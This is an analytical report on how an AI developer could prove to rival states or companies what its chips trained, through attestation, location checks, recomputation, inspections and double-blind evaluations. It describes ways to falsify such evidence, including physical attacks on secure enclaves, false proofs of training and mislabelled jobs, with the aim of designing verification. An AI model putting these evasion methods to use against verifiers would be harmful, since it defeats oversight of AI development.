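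Chip makers have much better records of their own sales. An American company or the US government might get access to Nvidia's, but the Chinese government would have to trust figures supplied by its rival. The records also don't show the real buyers of smuggled chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sets out MIRI's proposed treaty, estimates that smugglers had probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, including through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

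Location checks could show whether chips are still where their owner says they are. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which returns a signed reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Petrie and colleagues say this method can typically identify only the country a chip is in, although a server close to the chip could locate it much more precisely. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia says its GPUs can already collect the necessary timing data.

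*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank IAPS, estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET at Georgetown University, was more cautious and called the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It judged timed signals the best method when physical inspections follow up the leads. According to the report, the method should help catch smugglers but has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

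A developer could volunteer for location checks on every chip in its purchase records. It would then have to explain any chip that had moved far away or didn't reply. The rival can't run the checks without the developer's help, because the chips have to respond. Location checks also don't reveal what a chip is computing, and they don't cover chips missing from the purchase records.

### Satellite images and electricity

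A rival can get satellite images without the developer's permission. Epoch AI combines them with building permits to estimate the power and computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centres. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company announcements, which are not reliable enough alone.

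Koopmanschap and Barten found that images work well for sites using more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The most distinctive feature is the cooling equipment, and smaller sites can use the same kind as ordinary buildings. Their figures, combined with the speed assumed above, give the following:

| H100s at the site | Power | What is visible from above | Time to perform 10²⁵ operations |
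|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 9 to 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant beside a fairly small building | 1 month |

The 3,200 chips that could reach the EU threshold in 90 days would use only about 3 megawatts, so they could well escape notice. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single small study, in which a computer program found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the study didn't test sites that somebody had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they consider one at the top of that range difficult to hide.

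In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it. Several AI companies may rent space in the same data centre.

Electricity records could narrow the search, because data centres use a lot of power at a steady rate. But so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, a manageable number to investigate. Above 0.1 megawatts there are 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of other businesses use similar amounts of power. A rival state would also need cooperation from foreign electricity companies, which it is unlikely to get.

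### People who know

To hide a training run, a developer needs the people involved to keep it secret. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the paper on GPT-4, 529 in the one on Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one on Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others, such as builders and suppliers.

If 287 people knew about a hidden run and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 94% chance of at least one report. With only 20 people, the chance would be 18%. The real odds could be much lower, because a careful developer would choose people it trusted and watch them. The number of people who know is also likely to fall as AI does more of the work. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that Claude now leads suggests this is already happening.

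Whistleblowers can approach a rival or a journalist without the developer's consent, but a willing developer can make reporting much easier. Baker and colleagues suggest confidentially showing employees some of their employer's claims, so that they can recognise a false one, and arranging regular in-person meetings between employees and the verifier. A developer could set up both with an outside auditor now, without new hardware.

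A rival state can also use spies and intercept communications. Aarne and Petrie expect agencies to look for unexplained buildings, front companies, and AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changes. National agencies have found secret nuclear sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often relied on their tips. Nobody has published an estimate of how well this would work for AI, and a rival company has far fewer of these resources.

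The developer can make this intelligence more useful by publishing a list of its sites and the number of chips at each. If a rival then discovered 10,000 chips on an industrial estate that the list omitted, it would know that the developer had lied, whereas without a list it would learn only that the developer has more computing power than expected. An enemy could also use the list to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

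## How can the evidence be falsified?

A developer with no hidden chips could still mislead a rival by giving false evidence about the chips it has declared. Researchers and chip makers have documented several ways to do this, from forging signatures to putting genuine signatures on false records.

### Protection designed for someone else

The designers of confidential computing mainly wanted to protect against a dishonest cloud administrator who controls a server's software but doesn't tamper with its hardware. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) lists other possible attackers: customers on the same server, people with physical access to it, and the manufacturer or anyone in its supply chain, including anyone powerful enough to coerce suppliers. Chip makers explicitly exclude physical and supply-chain attackers from their guarantees.

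A developer vouching for its own chips has the kind of physical access that the attestation guarantees don't cover. It can keep a server for years in a building it controls and open the machine without being questioned. A developer with government backing may also be able to pressure suppliers.

ANSSI advises customers who fear a targeted attack by their cloud company to choose a company they trust, or to buy and guard their own hardware. A rival can do neither, because the hardware belongs to the developer. ANSSI also thinks the technology is too weak to stop targeted attacks by a hostile administrator, even though it was designed to stop administrators.

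In October 2025, academic researchers reported obtaining false attestations from current server processors to which they had physical access. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, wrote that the attack was cheap and simple, that it affected protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, and that users expect secure enclaves (another name for TEEs) to protect them against this kind of access.

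Chip makers differ on whether their guarantees cover physical attacks. In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept to its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no fix, for the same reason (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Nvidia's guarantee covers "basic" physical attacks but not "sophisticated" ones (Nertney and Mandakolathur, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, 2025). But the protected mode on Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper GPUs also needs an Intel or AMD processor, so it depends on hardware whose makers exclude physical attacks.

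This is a defensible position for a commercial product. Gloria Z notes that cameras and locked cages normally deter rogue data-centre staff, but here the developer owns the cameras and the keys.

A developer that rents chips from an independent cloud company can't easily open the machines, so its evidence is more credible. But an attestation doesn't identify who operates the machine, as Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues point out in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*. The cloud company would have to confirm separately that it hosts the chips, and a rival state would want to know whether the developer's government could give that company orders.

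### When a flaw comes to light

After the 2025 disclosure, Intel updated its list of withdrawn certificates so that the researchers' false reports would fail. This helps only verifiers that refresh their copy of the list. One sample checking tool relied on an old copy and would have kept accepting the reports. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how Intel issues updates for flaws within its guarantees and lets outsiders confirm through attestation that a machine has installed them. Makers sometimes also fix flaws outside their guarantees. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a different flaw that requires physical access to exploit.

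Security updates protect a customer's future data, but a rival usually wants to verify past training. If a training run ended in September and a flaw becomes public in November, updating the servers does not show whether the developer exploited the flaw in August. Withdrawing a certificate also casts doubt on any honest records that depend on it.

Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, security features built into AI chips will probably have irreparable flaws, though they allow that existing features might be good enough. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technology. Makers often can't repair flaws in the hardware itself after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

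Gloria Z is more hopeful and describes the security problems as numerous but fixable. These views are compatible, since a maker can fix a design in its next generation of chips while millions of older ones remain in use. Outside scrutiny would speed up the fixes, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's GPU protections, describes them as proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect. A short list of published flaws is therefore only weak evidence that such a system is secure.

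### True signatures on misleading descriptions

A developer can mislead a rival without forging a signature if the genuine one covers less than the rival assumes. ANSSI warns that the software in a protected area often comes from several suppliers, and that the attestation may not measure all of it. Gloria Z describes a similar problem with model fingerprints. A badly designed fingerprint can leave out properties that matter, so two models that behave significantly differently can have the same fingerprint.

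These gaps undermine the claim that a particular program ran. They also undermine test results, because the model that passed may not be the one the developer uses. An honest developer can leave a gap by accident, and would then have trouble convincing a rival of that.

The remedies are a precise public description of what each fingerprint covers, software builds that outsiders can reproduce, and independent review. Gloria Z says incomplete measurement has known solutions, while reproducible builds need effort and willingness. Neither problem requires new chips to solve. But ANSSI found in 2025 that the supporting software was immature and very difficult to use securely, and that no profile under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products, covered this use of TEEs.

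### Records that were false before the commitment

A commitment stops a developer from changing a record later, but the record may have been false when the developer committed to it. If the developer's own software wrote the record, the amount of computing, the list of datasets or the start and end times could be wrong, and every later check of the fingerprint would still succeed.

The published answer is to measure with devices that the developer does not control, such as traffic recorders and power sensors. Baker and colleagues prefer these to on-chip features because engineers can add some of them to existing servers and can design them for security instead of speed. Both sides could inspect a simple, open design and take apart a random sample of the devices. Precise measurements might require one device per chip, possibly millions in total. One per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.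 Pilots such as Amodo's have begun, but the methods for interpreting the readings are still incomplete.

Confidential computing can also interfere with independent measurement. A traffic recorder is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the developer shares the key, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips can encrypt the links between GPUs. Nvidia's full protected mode also switches off the counters that record what a GPU is doing, because they could reveal a customer's secrets. Gloria Z notes that the same counters could help a verifier compare declared work with actual use. A developer that turns on every protection may therefore make its own declarations harder to check.

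The measuring devices also need protection from tampering. A tamper-proof case would prevent it, while a tamper-evident one only leaves a trace for an inspector to find. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server cases among the equipment that engineers still have to design and manufacture.

Suppose servers could be sealed in cases that always revealed tampering. Inspectors could then check a random sample, as they would with training records. Sampling would be much better at detecting widespread tampering than at finding a single altered server. If a developer had opened 100 of its 10,000 servers, inspecting 300 would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If it had opened only one, inspectors would need to examine 9,500 for the same chance.

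A single altered server could decide the result of an audit that tests a finished model on one machine, though it would matter little in a training run spread over thousands. Baker and colleagues suggest running such tests, like recomputation, in a sealed facility where the verifier guards the computers. Nobody has yet built such a facility for use between rival states.

### False proofs of training

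Recomputation is meant to expose false records, but researchers have created false proofs that passed verification under its earliest version, proof of learning. False proofs undermine the claim that a model came from the declared data and training program, which is a serious problem if the developer wants to hide some of the real data.

Later work, including the memorisation tests of Choi and colleagues, made false proofs harder to produce. But detecting code and data designed to pass a partial repeat of the training is still an open problem, according to Baker and colleagues. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that existing schemes rely on rules of thumb and lack a proof of security. These schemes have survived the attacks that academics have published, but a developer could spend far more on finding a new attack and would have every reason to keep it secret.

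A verifier that distrusts the developer's type of chip could ask for a version of the code that runs on different hardware and compare the results. It could also simulate the chip in software, but a specialist told Baker and colleagues that this would cost around 10,000 times as much as using the chip itself, so it would be practical only for very small samples.

### Mislabelled work

False labels require the least technical skill. A developer could make its training look benign by describing a job as safety research when its purpose was to build a more capable model. It could also hide undeclared work by overstating the computing that a harmless job used, so that the chips appear to have done nothing else.

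Technical checks help verify computing totals, but no comparable check exists for a job's purpose. An auditor can repeat a sample of jobs to see how much computing they need. Gloria Z also describes random challenges, in which a verifier gives a chip a calculation that it can finish in time only if the declared model is already in its memory.

A verifier has to rely on people and the law for that. Staff interviews, whistleblower programmes and penalties for false statements are all possible today. Baker and colleagues note that interviews and whistleblower programmes depend on how loyal the people involved are and how well they lie. Penalties deter little if a government ordered the false label, because it is unlikely to prosecute anyone for it.

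Surprise visits would make several kinds of falsification riskier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now. It also cites an audit framework by Brundage and colleagues that reserves short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for the highest of its four levels, which they do not yet consider feasible. Inspectors can easily walk through a data centre, but establishing that nobody has altered its chips is much harder. In a unilateral disclosure, the developer would also have to invite the inspectors and let them choose the date.

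### How much should a rival discount the evidence?

The value of a piece of evidence depends on how often a dishonest developer could produce it too. Suppose an honest developer can always produce it and a dishonest one succeeds with probability *q*. Then

odds of honesty after seeing the evidence = odds before ÷ *q*

A rival that starts out 50% confident that the training is benign becomes about 95% confident after seeing evidence a cheat could fake 5% of the time. If a cheat could fake it half the time, the rival's confidence rises only to 67%, and if a cheat could always fake it, confidence stays at 50%.

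Nobody can measure *q* precisely, but it depends on the developer's resources. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* distinguishes between commercial actors, well-resourced groups outside government, and states. According to the paper, commercial actors are likely to look mainly for weaknesses in software and procedures, which existing techniques can address in principle. Well-resourced groups could physically attack some chips. States have laboratories that can examine and alter individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be uneconomical. The more serious danger from states is therefore a hidden change during design or manufacture that affects every chip.

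The paper concludes that verification hardware can be breakable as long as it makes cheating cost more than compliance for companies and other groups, and makes cheating by a state leave evidence, much as nuclear safeguards do. This is sensible for a treaty with regular inspections, but the evidence has no effect if nobody inspects the hardware. Cheap physical attacks also make it harder to keep cheating more expensive than compliance. And a frontier AI company, though a commercial actor, could easily afford the equipment of a well-resourced group.

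The paper rates how mature each method is, not how credible its evidence is, so the discounts below are rough inferences. "Near-term" means a method needs engineering but no basic research, and "needs R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Evidence | Maturity rating | Discount by a rival company | Discount by a rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation from the developer's own machines | Near-term using commercial technology; needs R&D to withstand a state | Substantial | Almost total |
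| Training records, checked by repeating samples | Needs R&D | Substantial | Heavy |
| Detecting training from physical readings | Deployable if the operator cooperates; near-term if it does not | Moderate, if an auditor controls the sensors | Substantial |
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Deployable | Small for amounts, heavy for purpose | Heavy |
| Physical inspection | Deployable | Small for what inspectors can see | Moderate, if inspectors choose the date |

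Some of the paper's assessments are out of date. Nvidia's newer systems extend GPU protection beyond the single chips the paper describes, and the tests on disguised training provide the systematic check of workload detection against deliberate evasion that the paper says was missing. Neither development makes attestation safe against a state that owns the chips. The paper cites an estimate that stronger on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. By that estimate, widespread use would be unlikely before late 2031 even if chip makers had started in April 2026.

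A developer can reduce rivals' doubts about its evidence sooner by combining types of evidence that would have to be faked separately. Suppose a cheating developer could fake an attestation half the time and an auditor's power readings a fifth of the time. If the two are independent, it could fake both only a tenth of the time, and a rival that was initially 50% confident that the training was benign would become about 91% confident after seeing both. But if the developer can access both the servers and the auditor's sensors without anyone noticing, both checks may fail together.

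## Can a rival trust the equipment without seeing the secrets?

The evidence may not convince a rival that distrusts the equipment's manufacturer, even if every chip is sound and every record is true. The rival could bring its own equipment, but then the developer has to worry that this equipment might collect its secrets.

### Trust in the chip maker

A chain of certificates links the signature on an attestation to the company that made the chip. To rely on Nvidia attestations from an American laboratory, the Chinese government would have to believe that Nvidia had never certified a false key and that no US agency had pressed the company to do so. Beijing's dealings with Nvidia suggest that Chinese officials would find this hard to believe.

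On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to reach or control a machine. The Trump administration had let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China only about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. TRT World reported that the regulator mentioned US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. The regulator did not describe a particular flaw. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty in Chinese law, so this one was a request for information rather than a finding.

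In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone remote access or control, and called such features a gift to hackers. Its main example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers soon found fundamental flaws in it. Nvidia did not object to optional software that the chip's owner controls. Attestation arguably fits that description, because the owner decides whether to request a report and whom to show it to.

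Nvidia's denial may well be true, but a company with something to hide would have said the same thing, so it gives a suspicious government no reason to change its mind. Nvidia can't easily offer better evidence. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on how hostile states could check each other's data centres, there is no accepted method for proving that an electronic system contains no hidden functions.

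Events in Washington have since made the Chinese worry about tracking look more plausible. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some way of checking that nobody has diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains that the US Commerce Department would choose the method, with options including inspections, company statements and signals from the chips themselves. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements potentially infeasible. But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom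 America, 2026).

Congress was then considering adding the bill and two other chip measures to its annual defence bill, a plan that Beijing had already denounced in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills. These events show that the US government may decide what goes into Nvidia's exported chips. They don't show that the H20 had a backdoor, and a chip that reports its location doesn't necessarily have an off switch.

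Several large Chinese internet companies have each received about 10,000 of Nvidia's H200s, a more powerful chip, but in November about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the delay to reluctance to depend on American technology. The delay is weak evidence that Beijing fears backdoors, because a government that only wanted to build up its own chip industry would also delay imports.

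Chinese officials want companies to favour Chinese processors for running models. Their motive hardly matters for attestation, because the United States has no more reason to trust a Chinese chip maker's certificates than China has to trust Nvidia's. The United States might trust an Nvidia attestation from a Chinese developer more than China would trust one from an American developer.

### What an inspection can give away

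A rival that distrusts Nvidia could ask to put its own equipment in the developer's data centre. A device that records network traffic might capture customers' questions and the model's answers. A computer that reruns samples of the training has to handle the code, the data and the weights. The engineers who install the equipment would also learn where the building is and how it is powered and cooled, which a saboteur could use.

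Companies already hesitate to give auditors, let alone rivals, this kind of access. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes how evaluators need to look inside a model to find suppressed abilities or dangerous knowledge, but developers refuse access because it might expose trade secrets.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) gave the general form of this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. An arms race is expensive for both sides, so in principle they would do better to agree on the same balance of power with fewer weapons. To trust each other they need monitoring, and monitoring can expose weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war. In simplified form, let *a* be the least openness that would reveal cheating in time, and *b* the most openness that the inspected state can safely allow. An agreement is possible only if

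*a* ≤ *b*

Coe and Vaynman argue that verifying an arms agreement usually takes more transparency than a state can safely allow. They tested the idea on the rivalry between the great powers before the Second World War, on the Cold War, and on Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. In Iraq, UN inspectors needed wide access to look for banned weapons, but American intelligence also used the inspections to eavesdrop on the security services that protected Saddam Hussein, so even an Iraqi government that complied fully would have had reason to fear them.

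Unilateral disclosure probably makes the condition harder to meet. The developer gets no inspection rights in return, so it has less reason to tolerate exposure, but the rival still needs to see just as much.

The rival may also have secrets to protect. Harack's example is a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons, whose questions may themselves contain dangerous information. A developer that saw the questions in advance could also train its model to pass. A workable system therefore has to hide the test from the developer as well as protect the developer's model from the rival.

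### Measuring a warhead behind a barrier

Nuclear weapons inspectors have worked on the same problem since the 1990s. Suppose a state promises to dismantle a warhead, and inspectors want to confirm that the object in the container is a real warhead. Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons, which a good detector can identify through the container wall. But a full set of readings would reveal what the warhead is made of and something about its design. If the inspectors came from a country without nuclear weapons, showing them the readings could breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

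The usual answer is an information barrier, which is equipment that measures something secret and shows only a yes or no. The detector and a small computer sit inside a shielded case. The computer compares the readings with properties that both sides chose beforehand, then switches on a green or red light.

A single yes or no reveals at most one bit of information, but repeated answers can reveal much more. If inspectors could change the minimum mass before each measurement, ten measurements could narrow the true mass to about a thousandth of the original range, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The host therefore has to insist on fixed thresholds and a limited number of measurements.

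Both sides also have to trust the device. The host must be sure that no secrets leak, which specialists call certification, and the inspectors must be sure that the light shows the true result, which they call authentication. These needs conflict. Once the device has measured a warhead, it may contain secrets, so the host won't let the inspectors take it apart. The inspectors can examine it beforehand, but the host will then want to check it for hidden transmitters and could alter it during that check.

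The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. They wanted the agency to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons, some of it still in secret shapes. They planned to check that plutonium was present, that its mix of isotopes was suitable for weapons, and that its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. Engineers developed prototype equipment and lawyers drafted a model agreement, but neither country submitted secret material for these checks. It remained difficult to give inspectors confidence in the equipment, but better equipment alone might not have saved the project, because both governments had lost interest.

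Britain and Norway started a similar collaboration in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the partners could test whether a country without them could take part in verification and learn nothing it shouldn't. In a 2009 exercise, Norwegians played the nuclear-armed host and Britons played the inspectors, using radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The two countries also designed an information barrier together and built working prototypes, which went further than the usual arrangement where one side builds a device and the other looks for faults in it.

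Seals and cameras let inspectors follow an object through the dismantling, but inspectors could not use them to establish that it had been a warhead. The partners also found no fully satisfactory way to confirm that a device left with the host was still the one they had designed together.

To make the device easier to trust, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser (2019) later built a radiation detector around the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors. The chip is simple enough to study in full, and nobody making it back then would have thought to sabotage a future warhead inspection. AI verification can't copy this idea directly, because an H100 has 80 billion transistors and a traffic recorder must run far faster than a 1970s processor can.

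Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston (2014) proposed avoiding the secret measurement altogether. The host secretly loads each detector with the negative of the image that a real warhead would produce. If the real image at some point is *x* and the loaded value is *N* − *x*, a neutron beam shone through a real warhead brings the total to

(*N* − *x*) + *x* = *N*

If the warhead is real, the total is the same everywhere apart from random noise, so the inspectors learn nothing about its design, while a fake would leave visible differences. The inspectors choose at random which detector goes with which object, so the host cannot prepare a special detector for a fake. The finished image contains no secret, so the host needs no computer to hide the result. Zero-knowledge proofs aim to do the same for AI training, but a training run is months of arithmetic rather than a physical object that a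 beam can pass through in one go.

### Equipment that both sides can accept

Computer data has one advantage over radiation: anyone can copy it exactly. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how the traffic recorder designed by Cankaya and colleagues could take advantage of this between states that share no trusted chip. According to the essay, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, despite decades of arms control talks, though each was willing to trust its own. So each side brings its own computer, and only light passes between them:

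1. A splitter with no electronics copies the signal on the fibre-optic cable leaving the data centre.
2. The rival's computer computes a fingerprint of that traffic.
3. The developer's computer does the same, and the developer forwards the rival's fingerprint only if the two match.
4. The rival later audits a sample, and each side repeats the work on its own second computer in a sealed room.

The rival's first computer sees everything that leaves the building. This would normally be unacceptable, but the developer tolerates it because the developer controls every way out and can check each message against the result from its own computer. The check is simple because the two computers' fingerprints must match exactly. Warhead inspectors have no equally simple check, since two detectors never give exactly the same reading.

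If the repeated work doesn't match, a neutral party's computer might examine it, or a team of people might have to visit. The essay calls most of the remaining work engineering. It expresses less confidence about training, because repeating a segment could occupy the whole data centre. It suggests that newer methods, which split training among loosely connected groups of chips, might allow smaller checks.

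Both sides could also build trust by inspecting one open design and then choosing devices at random, as Baker and colleagues suggested for sensors. Suppose the developer supplies 20 identical devices. The rival picks one to install and takes ten others home to dismantle. If the developer has rigged one device, the rival has a 5% chance of installing it. If the developer has rigged two, the chance that the rival installs one and finds nothing wrong with the ten it dismantles is 4.7%, and this chance keeps falling with more rigged devices.

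Random choice works well against tampering that an expert can see, but much less well if dismantling a device doesn't reveal the change. Researchers have shown, for example, that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by adjusting the chemical treatment of its silicon, which leaves the layout looking normal. If the same supplier made all 20 devices, all 20 could share the flaw. This is a good reason to use simple components and for each side to keep using some of its own equipment.

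Harack and colleagues propose a larger shared facility, called a mutually verified data centre, that both sides would oversee on neutral ground. Programs whose code both sides had read would check the developer's data against its earlier commitments.

The shared centre could be smaller than a training cluster, because it would repeat only samples of the work. It would be harder to agree on where to put the building, who guards it and whose chips it uses. Both sides would also have to trust the hardware that produced the original commitments.

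### Two trials of joint inspection

Organisations have already tried a small commercial version of this. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the 2024 pilot by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic. They wanted to find out whether two organisations could agree on a test and run it without showing each other their material. The institute and Anthropic each set up a server for its own material, and the test ran on a third machine in Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 in protected mode. The process had four steps:

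1. Each side provided a fake version of its material in the same format as the original.
2. A researcher used the fakes to write the test program, and attached rules for how it could use the originals.
3. Both sides read the program and signed their approval. They could also check the machine's attestation for themselves.
4. The originals travelled over encrypted connections into the protected area. The program ran, the researcher received the result, and the machine shut down.

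All this took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds, so people spent nearly all the time reaching agreement.

The pilot tested whether the procedure works more than whether it protects secrets. The "secrets" were public stand-ins, although Harack describes the demonstration as using private data. GPT-2 stood in for an Anthropic model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's test. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not protect either organisation's real confidential material. Trask and colleagues also warned that in a larger cluster, the timing of messages between chips could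 leak information about the model.

A newer trial did use real secrets. Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026 that outside evaluators had tested one of its commercial models in this way (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The nonprofit AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that no model had ever processed, supplied by MLCommons, an industry body that runs AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private test. Neither evaluator saw the model's weights or revealed the prompts to Google.

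The trial also included a way to inspect a program that contains trade secrets. The owner blacks out the sensitive parts, and the protected machine confirms that these parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The other side can then accept the code without seeing the blacked-out parts.

Google could not apply this to all of its code because some proprietary parts would have taken too much work to replace. AVERI therefore accepted a system it could not fully inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

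The guarantee assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker will not work together against the user. Here Google owned both the cloud and the model, so the evaluators' prompts were safe from Google only if the protected hardware and Google's verification service worked as promised. This arrangement seems reasonable for partners who mainly want to keep test questions from accidentally entering training data. A government that suspected Google of acting for the United States would hardly accept it. Both trials also tested finished models, so they offer little evidence about how well joint inspection would work for a training run.

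### Where the rival has to take part

A developer could prepare much of this equipment on its own, but some steps mean nothing unless the rival carries them out:

| Step | What the developer can do alone | What the rival has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing designs and code | Publish them | Have its own experts read them |
| Choosing devices at random | Supply spare devices | Pick the devices and dismantle some |
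| Recording traffic across a glass boundary | Install the splitter and its own computer | Supply and maintain the other computer |
| Repeating sampled work | Store the records | Choose the samples and provide a machine it trusts |
| Running a neutral data centre | Offer money and a site | Help to guard the building and inspect what goes in |
| Testing a model with secret questions | Supply the encrypted model | Write the questions |

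These schemes can't be purely unilateral, even if the developer is sincere, because the rival has to do its own part. If the developer picks the "random" devices to be dismantled, it can choose ones it hasn't tampered with. If it provides both computers at the glass boundary, matching fingerprints show only that its own two machines agree.

An auditor could take the rival's place in every row, as AVERI and Singapore's institute did for Google's trial. But the American and Chinese governments would probably each want their own engineers involved, and Chinese engineers would need permission from the US government as well as an invitation from the developer.

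Joining in would not commit the rival to any limit on its own AI work, but it would have to spend money and expert time. The developer might also infer from the rival's choice of tests what the rival fears or already knows. The rival may be reluctant to approve the equipment, because approval would make it harder to dismiss the results later. Shih and colleagues discuss joint research on verification methods that China and the United States could both trust. Engineers could do some of that work on test equipment, without real models or customers' data, before either government let the other's devices into a working data centre.

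## When does one-sided proof count as evidence of intent?

Even if a rival accepts the equipment and believes every record, it learns what certain chips did but not why the developer wanted to show it. A developer that means no harm would want to reassure its rival. A developer preparing something worse would also want its rival to relax, and the two might publish much the same records.

Car makers face a similar problem. They all say their cars are reliable, so the claim proves nothing. A ten-year warranty is more convincing because it would ruin a company whose cars break down but costs a maker of good cars very little. Economists and political scientists call such an act a costly signal. It reveals something about the sender because a sender with something to hide would lose too much by copying it.

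### Costs that fall only on the dishonest

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways national leaders can make their intentions believable. They can sink costs by spending money up front, such as on mobilising troops. Or they can tie their own hands, for example by making a public commitment that voters would punish them for breaking.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that two things vary here: when the sender pays, and whether the price depends on what the sender does later. That makes four kinds of cost, and CSET suggested AI examples of each in *Decoding Intentions* (2023):

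| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later behaviour change the price? | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building large facilities for testing models |
| Installment | Later | No | Accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Publicly promising to test models |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, the sender can earn some of it back | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

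Chip accounting is an installment cost because the developer has to keep paying for it. But a dishonest developer can keep paying too, which is a serious weakness. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why by examining how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state gains even more from calming its rivals than a restrained one does, because it keeps the chance to dominate them later. It would therefore accept any sunk or installment cost that a restrained state would accept.

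Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, states that a credible signal must be burdensome to a hypothetical dishonest sender but need not burden an honest one. For AI training, a disclosure is therefore evidence of good intentions only if a developer with something to hide would be less willing to make it.

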